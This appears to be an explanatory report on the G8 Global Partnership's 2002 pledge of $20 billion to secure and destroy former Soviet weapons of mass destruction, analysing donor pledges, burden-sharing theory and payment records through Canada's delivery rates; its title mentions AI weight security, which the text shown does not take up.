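# The G8 Global Partnership: who paid the $20 billion pledged in 2002, and what a shared fund for AI weight security could expect

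## What the G8 promised at Kananaskis in 2002

The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction is a programme in which governments pay to secure or destroy nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and the materials used to make them, in other countries. Specialists call this work threat reduction. The G8 leaders launched the programme on 27 June 2002 at their summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The G8 members were the United States, Canada, Japan, Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and Russia, and the European Union also took part. The G7, the same group without Russia, leads the partnership today. In 2002 the leaders pledged up to $20 billion over ten years, initially for work in Russia. The United States was to provide half and the other members the rest, so the plan was nicknamed "10 plus 10 over 10".

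### The Soviet stockpile and the American bill

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russia took the warheads back, but it could not afford to guard or destroy everything it now owned. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on 9 October 2002 (published in 2003 as *A Progress Report on 10 + 10 Over 10*), the chairman, Senator Joseph Biden, said Russia still had roughly 1,000 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons and an unknown quantity of biological pathogens. A single site held two million nerve gas shells. Russia's military budget was about $7 billion a year. Senator Richard Lugar added that only 40% of the Russian facilities with nuclear material had received any security improvements, and only half of those had complete systems.

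The United States had been paying to secure former Soviet weapons since the early 1990s. In November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow, Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn proposed using $400 million from the Pentagon's budget to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, move and guard their weapons. The Senate approved the proposal by 86 votes to 8. Spending started slowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. American officials could spend nothing in a recipient state until they had negotiated an "umbrella agreement" there, which set the legal status of American staff and the customs treatment of American goods. They spent little of the first $400 million in the year for which Congress had provided it.

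Spending had picked up by the mid-1990s and reached about $1 billion a year by 2002. The Pentagon's programme hardly grew, with Congress authorising between $300 million and $476 million for it every year from 1992 to 2002. The increase came from the Department of Energy, which paid for security at nuclear sites, and the State Department, which gave weapons scientists grants to keep them from selling their knowledge. By Lugar's count, the work had by then disposed of some 6,000 warheads and removed all nuclear weapons from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

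Congress never quite settled whether this was defence or foreign aid. Opponents argued that every dollar America spent on scrapping old Russian weapons let Russia spend a dollar on new ones. The House of Representatives fought for years over Shchuch'ye, a planned plant for destroying nerve-gas shells, and Congress barred construction money for it in the budgets for 2000 and 2001. By contrast, a task force for the Department of Energy described the possible theft of Russian weapons or materials in January 2001 as the most urgent unmet threat to American security. Nunn, quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *G-8 Adopts $20 Billion WMD Non-Proliferation Programme*, recalled that the task force had asked for a threefold increase in spending. President George W. Bush's first budget instead cut the Pentagon's programme by nearly 10% and the Department of Energy's by more than $100 million.

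### Why Washington wanted partners

Other rich countries had paid very little. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had provided over $7 billion between 1992 and 2002 and the rest of the G7 less than $1 billion. The Carnegie Endowment's *It Takes More Than Money* (2002) gives a lower American figure, $5 billion, and these totals depend heavily on who adds them up. The imbalance was clear on either count, and it caused more irritation as the budget rose. Akbulut's *The G8 Global Partnership* (2013) traces the initiative partly to Congress's demand that other wealthy countries carry more of the cost. John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, said in August 2002 that neither Russia nor America's partners should assume that Washington would do everything regardless of what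 they did themselves.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments abroad paid more attention to the complaint. Until then, poorly guarded Russian depots had mostly seemed an American concern. Now every G8 government had to think about what a terrorist group might do with the contents, and early in 2002 Bush proposed the "10 plus 10" formula to the others. Bayne (2002), in *Impressions Of The Kananaskis Summit, 26-27 June 2002*, credits the attacks with helping to persuade the rest of the G7. He also describes a trade in which the Americans agreed at the summit to a precise figure, up to $1 billion, for topping up a World Bank fund for poor countries' debt relief, which made the others readier to name a figure for Russia.

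The leaders' enthusiasm varied. Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, said that Russia bore the main responsibility but that Japan would contribute despite its difficult finances. President Vladimir Putin denied that Russian weapons were at risk of theft and said that the danger they posed was ecological. Russia resisted the donors' conditions on access and legal protection until the last moment, and Bush and Putin had to settle the matter between themselves.

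The United States gave up very little, because its half of the pledge came to $1 billion a year, which it was already spending. As Boese (2002) pointed out in *G-8 Leaders Agree to Fund Threat Reduction Programs*, the initiative only committed Washington to continue for another ten years. That had some value, given what Bush had done to the budget a year earlier. The other members had given less than $1 billion in eleven years, or under $100 million a year, so they would have to increase their spending more than tenfold to meet their half, which was also $1 billion a year. When Biden asked whether the United States might increase its own spending, Bolton did not rule it out but replied that the agreement was for 10 plus 10, not "15 + 5."

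### The statement, clause by clause

In their summit statement, the G8 leaders said they "will commit to raise up to $20 billion" over the next ten years for the kinds of projects they had just listed (G8 2002). Almost every phrase in that commitment matters for judging the outcome.

Few people at the time read "up to $20 billion" as a ceiling, although on a literal reading the leaders could have kept their word with $5 billion. Lugar told his colleagues that the United States had pledged "at least $10 billion", and Bolton said that Washington would press for total commitments to reach the $20 billion goal by the next summit. Since the governments treated the figure as a target when they wanted credit for it, it seems fair to hold them to it.

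By saying they "will commit to raise" the money, the leaders promised to make commitments later, and those commitments would be to find money, possibly from countries outside the G8, which the statement invites to contribute. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, acknowledged that day that "countries are going to have to go back and make commitments." RFE/RL (2002) reported that the leaders had "agreed in principle", which is about right.

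The ten-year pledge ran to June 2012. Parliaments approve budgets for much shorter periods, and Bolton admitted to the senators that nobody could really project spending ten years ahead, or perhaps even five.

The G8 promised to support projects "initially in Russia" but did not say when they would extend to other countries. It offered to negotiate with other recipients, including former Soviet states, if they accepted the same guidelines. Russia was in the odd position of both making the promise, as a G8 member, and receiving the help. Boese's list of countries that would raise the second $10 billion leaves Russia out, but Kenley Butler of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, writing a few months later, included it.

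The leaders then named four priority concerns:

- *Destroying chemical weapons.* Russia was falling far behind its obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that requires members to destroy their stocks.
- *Dismantling decommissioned nuclear submarines.* The American programme could dismantle only submarines that carried strategic missiles. Lugar wanted the rest dealt with too, since some carried cruise missiles or ran on highly enriched fuel.
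- *Disposing of fissile materials*, the uranium and plutonium from which a state or a terrorist group could build a bomb. The United States and Russia had already agreed to turn 34 tons of weapons-grade plutonium each into reactor fuel, and Lugar put the cost of the Russian half at about $2 billion.
- *Employing former weapons scientists*, in civilian research or business.

The leaders did not rank these, and they introduced them with the word "among", so the list was open. Eligible work more broadly covered non-proliferation, disarmament, counter-terrorism and nuclear safety, including environmental problems. This breadth suited governments with different priorities. Washington cared most about proliferation, while Moscow put chemical weapons and general-purpose submarines first. It also meant that money spent cutting up old submarines would count toward the $20 billion just as much as money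 spent guarding uranium.

Donors could also pay by forgiving debt. Russia had taken over all of the Soviet Union's foreign debt and owed part of it to the same governments that were now offering help. Alan Larson, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, explained the idea to a House committee in testimony published as *Larson Praises G-8 Initiative to Combat WMD Proliferation* (2002). If the United States and Russia agreed on a project costing $50 million over three years, the United States would release Russia from $50 million of debt payments over that period, and Russia would spend the money on the project. The deal would include agreed benchmarks and a right for the United States to suspend it. Other creditors were less enthusiastic, and according to Butler, Germany had reportedly offered new money to avoid debt exchange altogether.

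### Principles and guidelines

Two lists follow the promise. One sets out six principles for all countries, including non-members. They call on states to strengthen the non-proliferation treaties, account for dangerous materials and keep them secure, protect the buildings that house them, police borders against smuggling, control exports, and reduce stocks, on the reasoning that smaller stocks give terrorists less chance of acquiring the materials. Four of the six include help for states that lack the means to comply, but none specifies a sum.

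The nine guidelines concern the projects, and they set out what donors wanted from Russia in return for money. Three of them carried most of the weight:

- *Monitoring and access.* Donors and recipient agree on auditing and other checks, so that the donor can confirm the work and trace the money, and the donor's representatives can visit the sites where the work goes on.
- *Tax exemption.* The aid is free of taxes, duties and other charges. Otherwise part of every grant would end up in the Russian treasury.
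- *Liability.* The recipient protects donors, their staff and their contractors against legal claims. A contractor handling nerve gas or reactor fuel could otherwise face ruinous damages after an accident.

The other guidelines require safe and environmentally sound work, clear milestones, peaceful use of whatever the donor supplies, open procurement where security allows, legal immunities for government representatives and protection of sensitive information. Bolton called the guidelines "bare minimums" that governments needed before they could face their parliaments. But legal agreements should contain these elements only "as necessary", and access need only be "adequate". Digges (2002), reporting for the environmental group Bellona the day after the summit, wrote that Russia had pledged "sweeping access" to its weapons sites, which goes well beyond the text. Each donor still had to negotiate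 its own agreement with Russia, and those talks could reopen the disputes over access and liability that had left earlier money unspent.

### What the leaders left out

The statement does not specify national shares, not even the United States' intended half. The White House's *Fact Sheet G-7/8 Kananaskis Summit Day Two* (2002) states that the United States "intends to provide half of the total funding". No document from the summit divided the other half among the remaining members, who announced their national pledges separately over the following months.

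The pledge set no timetable for payment either, so a government that paid nothing until 2011 and everything in 2012 would have complied. The leaders promised a yearly review, but they set no interim targets to compare the figures with.

The text's only sanction allows a donor to suspend or end a project that misses its milestones, so a donor that misses its own pledge faces embarrassment at most. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores members on whether they carry out summit commitments. *Looking Back at Canada's 2002 G8 Kananaskis Summit* (Kirton 2025) gives a score of 63% for non-proliferation in the year after Kananaskis, against an average of 68% across all subjects. That score covers only the first year of a ten-year pledge, so it shows little about whether members paid the full sum.

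The partnership had no common fund and no common method of accounting. Each government would choose its projects, run them under its own agreement and report its spending by its own rules. Bolton told the senators that this was deliberate, because each country knew its own political system best and nobody wanted a new bureaucracy. He also conceded that officials were only beginning to understand one another's accounting systems. The leaders included a one-sentence rule on which spending counts, but they fixed no exchange rate for pledges in other currencies, made no allowance for inflation and did not say how to value a forgiven debt.

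### Four terms for checking a pledge

Officials and analysts in 2002 used the word "committed" loosely, so checking the promise requires narrower definitions. Butler reported that about $15 billion of the $20 billion "had been committed" by October 2002, when governments had done little more than announce intentions. The G8's own rule also applies the word to money already paid out.

A *pledge* is a government's public statement of how much it intends to give, and it is not legally binding. *Funds committed* are sums the government has assigned to named projects but has not necessarily spent. *Funds expended* are sums it has paid out. The *delivery rate* is funds expended by a given date divided by the pledge, with both in the same currency.

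A government might pledge €100 million in 2002 for the following ten years. By the end of 2007 it has assigned €60 million to a submarine shipyard and a chemical weapons plant and has paid them €35 million, so its delivery rate is 35%. A minister could truthfully announce that the country had "committed" 60%, or even the whole €100 million. If the government pays another €45 million by the middle of 2012, its final delivery rate is 80%, with €20 million of the pledge unpaid.

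## Working out each donor's share

The Kananaskis statement did not say how much each country would give, but every G8 member had named a figure within a year. Three lists record these pledges. In January 2003, the Foreign Office minister Mike O'Brien gave the UK Parliament a written answer listing each pledge in the currency in which it was made. The G8's officials produced their own list for the Evian summit that June, and Washington File, the American government's news service, published it in full in *G-8 Partnership Makes Progress in Effort to Prevent Spread of WMD* (2003). Michèle Flournoy gave a House subcommittee an updated list in *The G-8 Global Partnership* (2005), having converted the pledges into dollars at the exchange rates of 4 May 2005. She was then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that led a 22-member research project on the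 partnership.

### What each government pledged

| Donor | O'Brien, January 2003 | Evian report, June 2003 | Flournoy, June 2005 | In May 2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Russia | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Germany | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion | up to $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Italy | $1 billion | €1 billion | €1 billion | $1.3 billion |
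| European Union | not listed | €1 billion | €1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| France | €750 million | €750 million | €750 million | $971 million |
| Canada | C$1 billion | C$1 billion | C$1 billion | $800 million |
| United Kingdom | up to $750 million | $750 million | $750 million | $750 million |
| Japan | $200 million | $200 million | "a little more than" $200 million | $200 million |

The lists disagree about which currencies Germany and Italy used for their pledges. O'Brien had Germany in euros and Italy in dollars, and Flournoy had the reverse. This made little difference in the summer of 2002, when a euro was worth about a dollar. By May 2005 a euro was worth about $1.30, so Germany's pledge was either $1.5 billion or $1.9 billion, depending on the list. The Evian list is the better source because the G8's own officials drew it up, though they described all the pledges as "firm national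 commitments of up to" the sums shown.

Flournoy's total of $17.1 billion consists of pledges of $10 billion from the United States, $5.5 billion from the other six G7 members, $1.3 billion from the European Union and $0.2 billion from nine countries outside the G8. Russia's $2 billion would bring the total to $19.1 billion, but Flournoy left it out when she told the subcommittee that the G8 was almost $3 billion short of its goal. Using Germany's pledge in euros would have raised her total to about $17.5 billion.

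Roughly $1 billion of the 2005 total came from the US dollar's fall, not from any government deciding to give more. The Canadian dollar and the euro both rose against it between 2002 and 2005. At mid-2002 exchange rates, the G7 members other than the United States and the European Union had promised about $5.9 billion, not $6.8 billion.

The G8 had invited other countries to contribute, and officials tried to recruit them at information meetings in Ottawa, in Paris on 8 April 2003 and in Washington on 25 April. Finland, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland had announced their interest by the Evian summit, and Flournoy's 2005 list has nine donors from outside the G8. The last column below divides a tenth of each pledge by the country's 2002 gross domestic product (GDP), using figures from the OECD's *Main Economic Indicators* (2003).

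| Donor outside the G8 | Pledge | In May 2005 dollars | Yearly pledge as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | €100 million | $129 million | 0.0068 |
| Sweden | €10 million and $20 million | $33 million | 0.0014 |
| Netherlands | €24.1 million | $31 million | 0.0007 |
| Finland | €15 million | $19 million | 0.0014 |
| Switzerland | CHF15 million | $13 million | 0.0005 |
| Australia | A$10 million | $7.8 million | 0.0002 |
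| New Zealand | NZ$1.2 million | $0.9 million | 0.0001 |
| Czech Republic | $225,000 | $0.2 million | below 0.0001 |
| Poland | $100,000 | $0.1 million | below 0.0001 |

Together these nine economies were almost exactly the size of Germany's, but they pledged $234 million, compared with Germany's $1.5 billion. More than half of the $234 million came from Norway, whose land border with Russia is close to the Northern Fleet's bases.

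### Pledges as a share of national income

Flournoy also divided each G8 member's yearly pledge by its GDP. Russia came first with 0.0148%, followed by the United States with 0.0096%, and Japan came last with 0.0006%. A footnote to the table, as printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, cites the CIA's *World Factbook* for 2003 as the source of her GDP figures. They are evidently figures at purchasing power parity, which value each country's output at American prices, because Russia's yearly pledge of $200 million equals 0.0148% of its GDP only if that GDP is about $1.35 trillion. The World Bank's *Size of the economy* (World Development Indicators, 2004) put Russia's gross national income in 2002 at $1,165 billion by purchasing power and $306.6 billion by exchange rates.

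The CIA's *Country Comparison* notes that the choice of GDP measure hardly matters for rich countries but can make a very large difference for poorer ones. The next table repeats Flournoy's figures and then recalculates them with GDP at market exchange rates (gross national income for Russia). The last column also converts the pledges at mid-2002 exchange rates, with a euro at $1 and a Canadian dollar at $0.65. That column is the more consistent comparison, because Flournoy compared pledges in 2005 dollars with incomes from 2002.

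| Member | Flournoy's figure (%) | Market-rate GDP, pledge in 2005 dollars (%) | Market-rate GDP, pledge in 2002 dollars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 0.0148 | 0.0652 | 0.0652 |
| United States | 0.0096 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
| Italy | 0.0090 | 0.0110 | 0.0084 |
| Canada | 0.0087 | 0.0112 | 0.0091 |
| Germany | 0.0069 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |
| France | 0.0063 | 0.0068 | 0.0052 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0049 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
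| Japan | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Russia's share is more than four times as large at market exchange rates as at purchasing power parity. Which figure is fairer to Russia depends on what the money bought. Rubles paid to Russian workers to scrap a submarine buy a lot of work, so purchasing power is a reasonable measure of what the country gave up. It is a poor measure for anything Russia had to import. Japan, at the other end of the table, had the group's second-largest economy but pledged about a twentieth as much of its income as the United States did by either measure.

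The order of the donors in between is less stable. Canada and Italy overtake the United States in the middle column and fall behind it again in the last. A legislator could therefore have cited a defensible table to argue either that America was doing more than its allies or that it was doing less.

### Four ways to divide the bill

Whether a share is fair depends on the sharing key, the rule that divides a joint cost among the payers. The G8 never agreed on a key beyond an informal half-and-half split, but governments appealed to at least four, mostly without naming them.

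The "10 plus 10" formula was a matching key, in which the largest donor names a sum and the other donors together match it. Its main advantage is that it is simple enough for leaders to settle at a summit, but it does not divide the second half among the other donors, so each can wait for the rest. The American half also did not depend on the match. The United States had promised only to maintain its existing spending, so a Japanese or British pledge brought in no additional American money.

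An ability-to-pay key divides the cost according to income. The simplest version charges every country the same percentage of GDP. A steeper version, like an income tax, charges a higher percentage to countries with higher income per person. Under the steeper version, Russia ($2,130 per person in 2002) would have owed almost nothing, while Japan ($34,010) and the United States ($35,400) would have owed the most.

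Another method sets each donor's share by the benefit it receives. The economists Olson and Zeckhauser, whose theory comes up below, used this standard for alliances, so a country that gets a third of the benefit pays a third of the cost. It suits a military alliance reasonably well, but the benefit of securing loose nuclear material is preventing a terrorist attack in a city nobody can name beforehand, so there is no agreed way to measure it. Each government would also have a reason to understate its fear of an attack. Norway's pledge looks like a payment for benefit received, since it was much larger than the pledges of similar countries farther from Russia's Arctic coast. Poland doesn't fit this pattern, since it also borders Russia but offered only $100,000.

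The last key for dividing the cost is responsibility for the hazard, which would have assigned nearly all of it to Russia. Japan's prime minister came close to this position at the summit. The moral claim is hard to fault, but the donors were there because Russia could not afford the work, and the weapons would have stayed where they were if nobody had paid for it.

### Dividing $10 billion by GDP

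The simplest measure of ability to pay is GDP, which can be used to divide the $10 billion that the United States did not pledge. The other six G7 members had a combined GDP of $10,873 billion in 2002. Japan produced $3,993 billion of this, or 36.7%, so its share would have been $3.67 billion. The table shows the same calculation for each of the six.

| Member | GDP in 2002 ($ billion) | Share of $10 billion by GDP | Pledge (2005 dollars) | Pledge as % of share | Same, with its part of the EU pledge |
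|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3,993 | $3.67 billion | $0.20 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Germany | 1,984 | $1.82 billion | $1.50 billion | 82% | 99% |
| United Kingdom | 1,564 | $1.44 billion | $0.75 billion | 52% | 69% |
| France | 1,431 | $1.32 billion | $0.97 billion | 74% | 90% |
| Italy | 1,184 | $1.09 billion | $1.30 billion | 119% | 136% |
| Canada | 717 | $0.66 billion | $0.80 billion | 121% | 121% |
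| All six | 10,873 | $10.00 billion | $5.52 billion | 55% | 65% |

The last column divides the European Union's $1.3 billion among its fifteen member states at the time, again by GDP, because the EU has no taxpayers other than theirs. It credits Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy with their parts. With these included, Germany is almost exactly at its share and France is not far below.

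Japan accounts for most of the gap. It pledged $3.5 billion less than its share, and the six together fell $4.5 billion short. Measuring income at purchasing power parity makes Japan's economy look smaller, but lowers its share only to $3.1 billion. Flournoy found it striking that Japan, a world leader in development aid, ranked last. The United Kingdom also fell well short, pledging about half its share, or two-thirds counting the EU money. Exchange rates explain much of the Canadian and Italian surpluses. In 2002 dollars, Canada pledged 99% of its share and Italy 92%.

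Applied to the whole $20 billion, the same key gives the United States a share of $9.8 billion, because it produced 48.8% of the G7's GDP in 2002. "10 plus 10" therefore divided the money between the United States and the rest very nearly in proportion to GDP, whether or not anyone had intended it. Counting all fifteen EU members on the other side lowers the American share to $8.8 billion, so $10 billion looks slightly high. The United States accounted for 59% of the pledges as they stood in 2005, leaving Russia out.

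Russia does not fit this calculation because it was paying to clean up its own arsenal. If it had joined the other six in dividing the $10 billion, its share by exchange-rate income would have been about $270 million, and it pledged more than seven times that.

### Why the largest payer carries more

Before Kananaskis the imbalance was much greater. By the State Department's figures, the United States, with half the G7's income, had paid at least seven-eighths of the cost. American senators tended to blame this on the allies' lack of will. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) had offered a different explanation for the same complaint about NATO.

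A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid for it, and one member can enjoy it without leaving less for the rest. Deterrence is the usual example, and securing a Russian warhead against theft by terrorists is another. A government deciding how much to contribute weighs only the benefit to its own country against the full cost of its contribution.

Olson and Zeckhauser called their two allies Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. As an invented example, suppose the first dollar spent on joint security is worth $3 to Big Atlantis, and the value of each further dollar drops by 20 cents for every billion dollars that either country spends. For Little Atlantis, the value starts at $1.20 and drops by 10 cents. Alone, each country would spend until another dollar brought it only a dollar of benefit, so Big Atlantis would stop at $10 billion and Little Atlantis at $2 billion.

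When they form an alliance, Little Atlantis finds that Big Atlantis has already bought $10 billion of security. Another dollar of spending would be worth only 20 cents to Little Atlantis, so it pays nothing. Big Atlantis keeps paying the whole $10 billion, because any cut would lose it more in security than it saved in money. Together they buy too little. At $10 billion, another dollar is worth $1 to Big Atlantis and 20 cents to Little Atlantis, or $1.20 in all, and both would gain if they found a way to raise spending to about $10.7 billion. In general, each country stops spending when its own benefit from another dollar falls to a dollar, but the group would do best to continue until the members' combined benefit falls to a dollar.

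Contributions to real alliances are less lopsided. A country that gets free security is in effect richer, and it usually spends some of the gain on more security. Governments also contribute more because they get private advantages from doing so, such as influence or an army they can use for other purposes.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea with rank correlations, which are 1 when two orderings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Among 14 NATO members in 1964, the correlation between national product and the percentage of it spent on defence was 0.49. Among 97 UN members, richer countries tended to do better at meeting their assessed contributions, with a correlation of 0.40. For foreign aid, the correlation was 0.77 in one set of figures and 0.44 in another, and the lower figure was too weak to be conclusive for 12 donors.

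By the same test, larger economies tended to promise a larger share of their GDP in the 2005 pledges. Across the seven G7 members and the nine countries outside the G8, the correlation between GDP and the yearly pledge as a percentage of GDP is 0.62, which is stronger than in NATO. Among the G7 members alone, there is no clear pattern. The correlation is −0.54 with pledges in 2005 dollars and −0.14 in 2002 dollars, and seven countries are too few to conclude more from either number. Relative to GDP, Canada, the smallest economy of the seven, made one of the largest pledges, and Japan, the second largest economy, made the smallest pledge.

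The theory explains the gap between the G7 and the small donors, but the gap could also exist because the G7 governments had agreed to a joint target of $20 billion, while Finland and New Zealand had volunteered. Olson and Zeckhauser could explain Japan's low pledge by supposing that Japan valued Russian threat reduction less than Canada did, and they allowed for geography and ideology in the same way. But the only evidence of that low valuation is the low pledge itself, so the explanation would fit any pledge.

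Their advice to governments has held up better than the size rule. They thought moral appeals were useless and possibly harmful, because small payers were following their interests just as large ones were, and they recommended changing the incentives instead. NATO had done so for its shared pipelines and supply depots, where members negotiated fixed percentages of whatever the alliance built. A country with a 5% share got a dollar's worth of pipeline for five cents. The smaller allies paid more for these projects, relative to their income, than the larger ones did. The correlation between national income and the percentage of it spent on the projects was −0.54. The fixed percentages are not the whole reason, because most of the facilities were in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries. The economist Thomas Schelling had proposed extending the method by fixing each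 ally's percentage and leaving the total open. At Kananaskis the G8 fixed the total but not the percentages.

### When safety depends on the weakest member

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so that a dollar from one country is as good as a dollar from another. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the members' contributions and X is the protection that everyone gets, he distinguished three rules:

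- *Summation:* X = x₁ + x₂ + … , the ordinary case.
- *Weakest link:* X = the smallest contribution.
- *Best shot:* X = the largest contribution.

*Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* repeats the standard illustration of the weakest-link rule, an island where each landowner builds a stretch of dyke. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so the height of the others makes no difference. The article also gives smallpox eradication as an example among states, since one country that did not vaccinate could have undone the work of the rest.

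Free riding is much harder under the weakest-link rule. An owner who lowers his dyke lowers his own protection by the full amount, and extra height on other dykes can't make up for it. Hirshleifer showed that groups underprovide a public good much less under this rule than under summation, and most under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in games where players moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed this ranking.

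The weakest-link rule works well for equal members but creates a problem for unequal ones. Suppose that Big and Little Atlantis share an island and that their valuations are as before, except that X is now the height of the lower dyke. Little Atlantis stops at 2, so Big Atlantis has no reason to build its own dyke higher. Yet at that height another unit of X is worth $2.60 to Big Atlantis, and raising both dykes by one unit costs $2, so Big Atlantis gains by paying to raise both, up to a height of 5. Threat reduction follows the same logic when a rich state pays for locks and fences at a poorer state's depots. But if Little Atlantis expects the help, it can stop paying for its own dyke altogether, and opponents of threat reduction in Congress had suspected Russia of doing the same.

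In the Global Partnership, the links were Russian sites, not donors. A fence around a badly guarded depot worked equally well whether Japan or Canada paid for it. The donors were therefore in the summation case, where each is tempted to leave the bill to others, and the table supports this. Canada pledged about twenty times as much of its income as Japan did, which would have gained it nothing if each donor's contribution had been a link.

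The weakest-link rule has more to do with where the money went. The risk of theft depends on the worst-guarded store of uranium or pathogens, and Flournoy reported that only 46% of Russia's nuclear warheads and materials had received any security upgrade by 2005. She complained that the partners were concentrating on Russia's two priorities, chemical weapons and old submarines, possibly at the expense of this more urgent work. Scrapping submarines follows the summation rule, since each hull removed reduces the number left, but it does nothing to secure the weakest depot.

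## Checking what each donor paid

The best record of payments is the annex to the partnership's annual report. The Global Partnership Working Group, made up of officials from the member governments, met four or five times a year and collected a list of projects from each government. Most lists give the funds committed and the funds spent for each project. Canada and the United Kingdom also published their own annual reports with sections on funding, such as the Government of Canada's *Global Partnership Program* and the UK government's *Eighth Annual Report 2010* (2010).

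The two sums are often far apart in GPWG (2005), the annex for the first three years. Canada had committed C$120 million to dismantling twelve Russian submarines, signed contracts with the shipyard for C$56.4 million, and paid C$10.7 million. Only the C$10.7 million counts toward a delivery rate.

The national lists follow no common format. The American list covers payments up to September 2004, the German list up to December 2004 and the Japanese list up to July 2005. Russia counted from January 2002, six months before the summit. France, Italy and Denmark entered no payments at all. The British list is headed "millions", but its figures must be in thousands, because otherwise Britain would have spent £6.6 billion on cutting up two submarines. *The Global Partnership* (Wintrol, 2006) states that no comprehensive accounting was available, so anyone who wants a total for one of these donors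 has to add up its projects line by line.

A donor that paid evenly over the ten years would have paid 30% of its pledge by June 2005, about 58% by spring 2008 and 79% by May 2010. A low rate in 2005 proves little, because the pledge set no timetable and a chemical weapons plant costs much less to design than to build. Those reasons are less likely to explain a low rate in 2010.

### The United States and Russia

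The United States pledged $10 billion. The Energy Department's lines in GPWG's 2005 annex add up to $828 million paid between June 2002 and September 2004. The Pentagon's spending on missiles, bombers, warhead security and some smaller programmes brings the total to $1.3 billion. That leaves out the Pentagon's chemical and biological weapons work and the State Department's grants to scientists, so the United States had paid at least 13% of its pledge after 27 months.

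Some of the money dated from before Kananaskis. For dismantling weapons in Ukraine, the Pentagon recorded spending $53.3 million but committing only $1.1 million, so it must have committed most of the money in earlier years. The Energy Department, by contrast, had committed $13.9 million to shrinking Russia's uranium and plutonium stocks faster, but had paid none of it and planned to move it to other uses.

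By spring 2008 the United States had paid about $5 billion, half its pledge, according to *Nonproliferation*, the G7 Research Group's assessment of the year after the 2008 summit. This was somewhat behind an even pace. To finish on time, Washington had to pay about $1.2 billion a year until 2012, up from an average of less than $900 million. That was a stretch but plausible, since it had been spending about $1 billion a year before the summit. Akbulut reports, from the 2010 annex, that about $1.7 billion of the spending between 2002 and 2009 went to countries outside the former Soviet Union, well beyond the original area.

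The largest early expense was security at nuclear sites, which had received $534 million by September 2004. The money paid for quick upgrades covering 46% of roughly 600 tons of Russian uranium and plutonium, evidently the figure that Flournoy gave Congress. The Energy Department had also begun work on fossil-fuel power stations to replace three reactors that still made weapons-grade plutonium, and its grants had funded work for 8,200 weapons scientists, engineers and technicians.

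Donors could pay for something that Russia then left unused. The United States built a storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, that could hold thousands of bombs' worth of fissile material, and handed it over in 2003. Three years later, Wintrol reported that the facility was still empty because the two governments disagreed about oversight. Its full cost nevertheless counts toward the American delivery rate.

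Russia is the clearest case of a donor that paid more than it promised. It pledged $2 billion and had spent 42% of that, $832 million, by June 2004. The G7 Research Group found that it had passed $2 billion by 2008. For 2002 to 2012, Akbulut gives $5 billion for destroying chemical weapons and $618 million for dismantling submarines, which together are 2.8 times the pledge. The $5 billion figure dates from 2010 and includes spending that was still planned, so the exact multiple is uncertain, but the 2008 finding already puts Russia above its pledge.

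By June 2005 Russia had destroyed 903 tonnes of its most dangerous chemical agents and had about 39,000 tonnes left. It had destroyed 18,000 tonnes, or 45% of the stockpile, by December 2009 (G8 2010) and 19,600 tonnes a year later (G8 2011). Foreign donors contributed to most of the destruction plants. By a Russian count, assistance from 16 countries had reached 19.5 billion roubles by January 2009, or about $600 million at the exchange rate of the time. That total seems to cover only chemical weapons work. If so, foreign money was a small supplement to Russia's own spending in the area where donors were most active.

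### Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom

Germany pledged €1.5 billion, according to the G8 officials' record at Evian. By December 2004 it had paid €150 million, or 10%. Wintrol gives a higher figure of $206.5 million out of $1.5 billion, or 14%. This does not quite match the annex, because €150 million equals $206.5 million only if a euro is worth about $1.38, and in May 2005 it was worth about $1.30. She may have used a slightly later German total. She also compared payments converted from euros with a pledge in dollars, which overstates the share Germany paid if the pledge was in euros.

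For 2008 the G7 Research Group wrote that Germany had contributed "less than USD1 billion", which fits any delivery rate from zero to two-thirds. The group judged Germany on track anyway. A floor for German commitments, though not for payments, comes from adding up the large projects:

- €167 million for security at Russian nuclear sites between 2003 and 2010
- €151 million for a store at Saida Bay, near Murmansk, to hold the reactor compartments of 120 submarines
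- €140 million for the chemical weapons plant at Pochep
- €78.5 million for the chemical weapons plants at Gorny and Kambarka
- €21.5 million for a spent fuel store at Mayak, a project that Britain had previously supported

That is about €560 million, or 37% of the pledge. The true figure is probably higher, because the list leaves out Saida Bay money from 2006 onward.

Germany has more finished work than most donors. By 2010 Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons at Gorny and Kambarka, and the Saida Bay store was in operation. These results don't establish what share of its pledge Germany ultimately paid.

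Canada's record is the easiest to follow. It pledged C$1 billion, and three dates show how it paid:

| Date | Funds expended | Delivery rate | Even pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | C$82 million | 8% | 29% |
| November 2008 | C$400 million | 40% | 64% |
| May 2010 | C$651 million | 65% | 79% |

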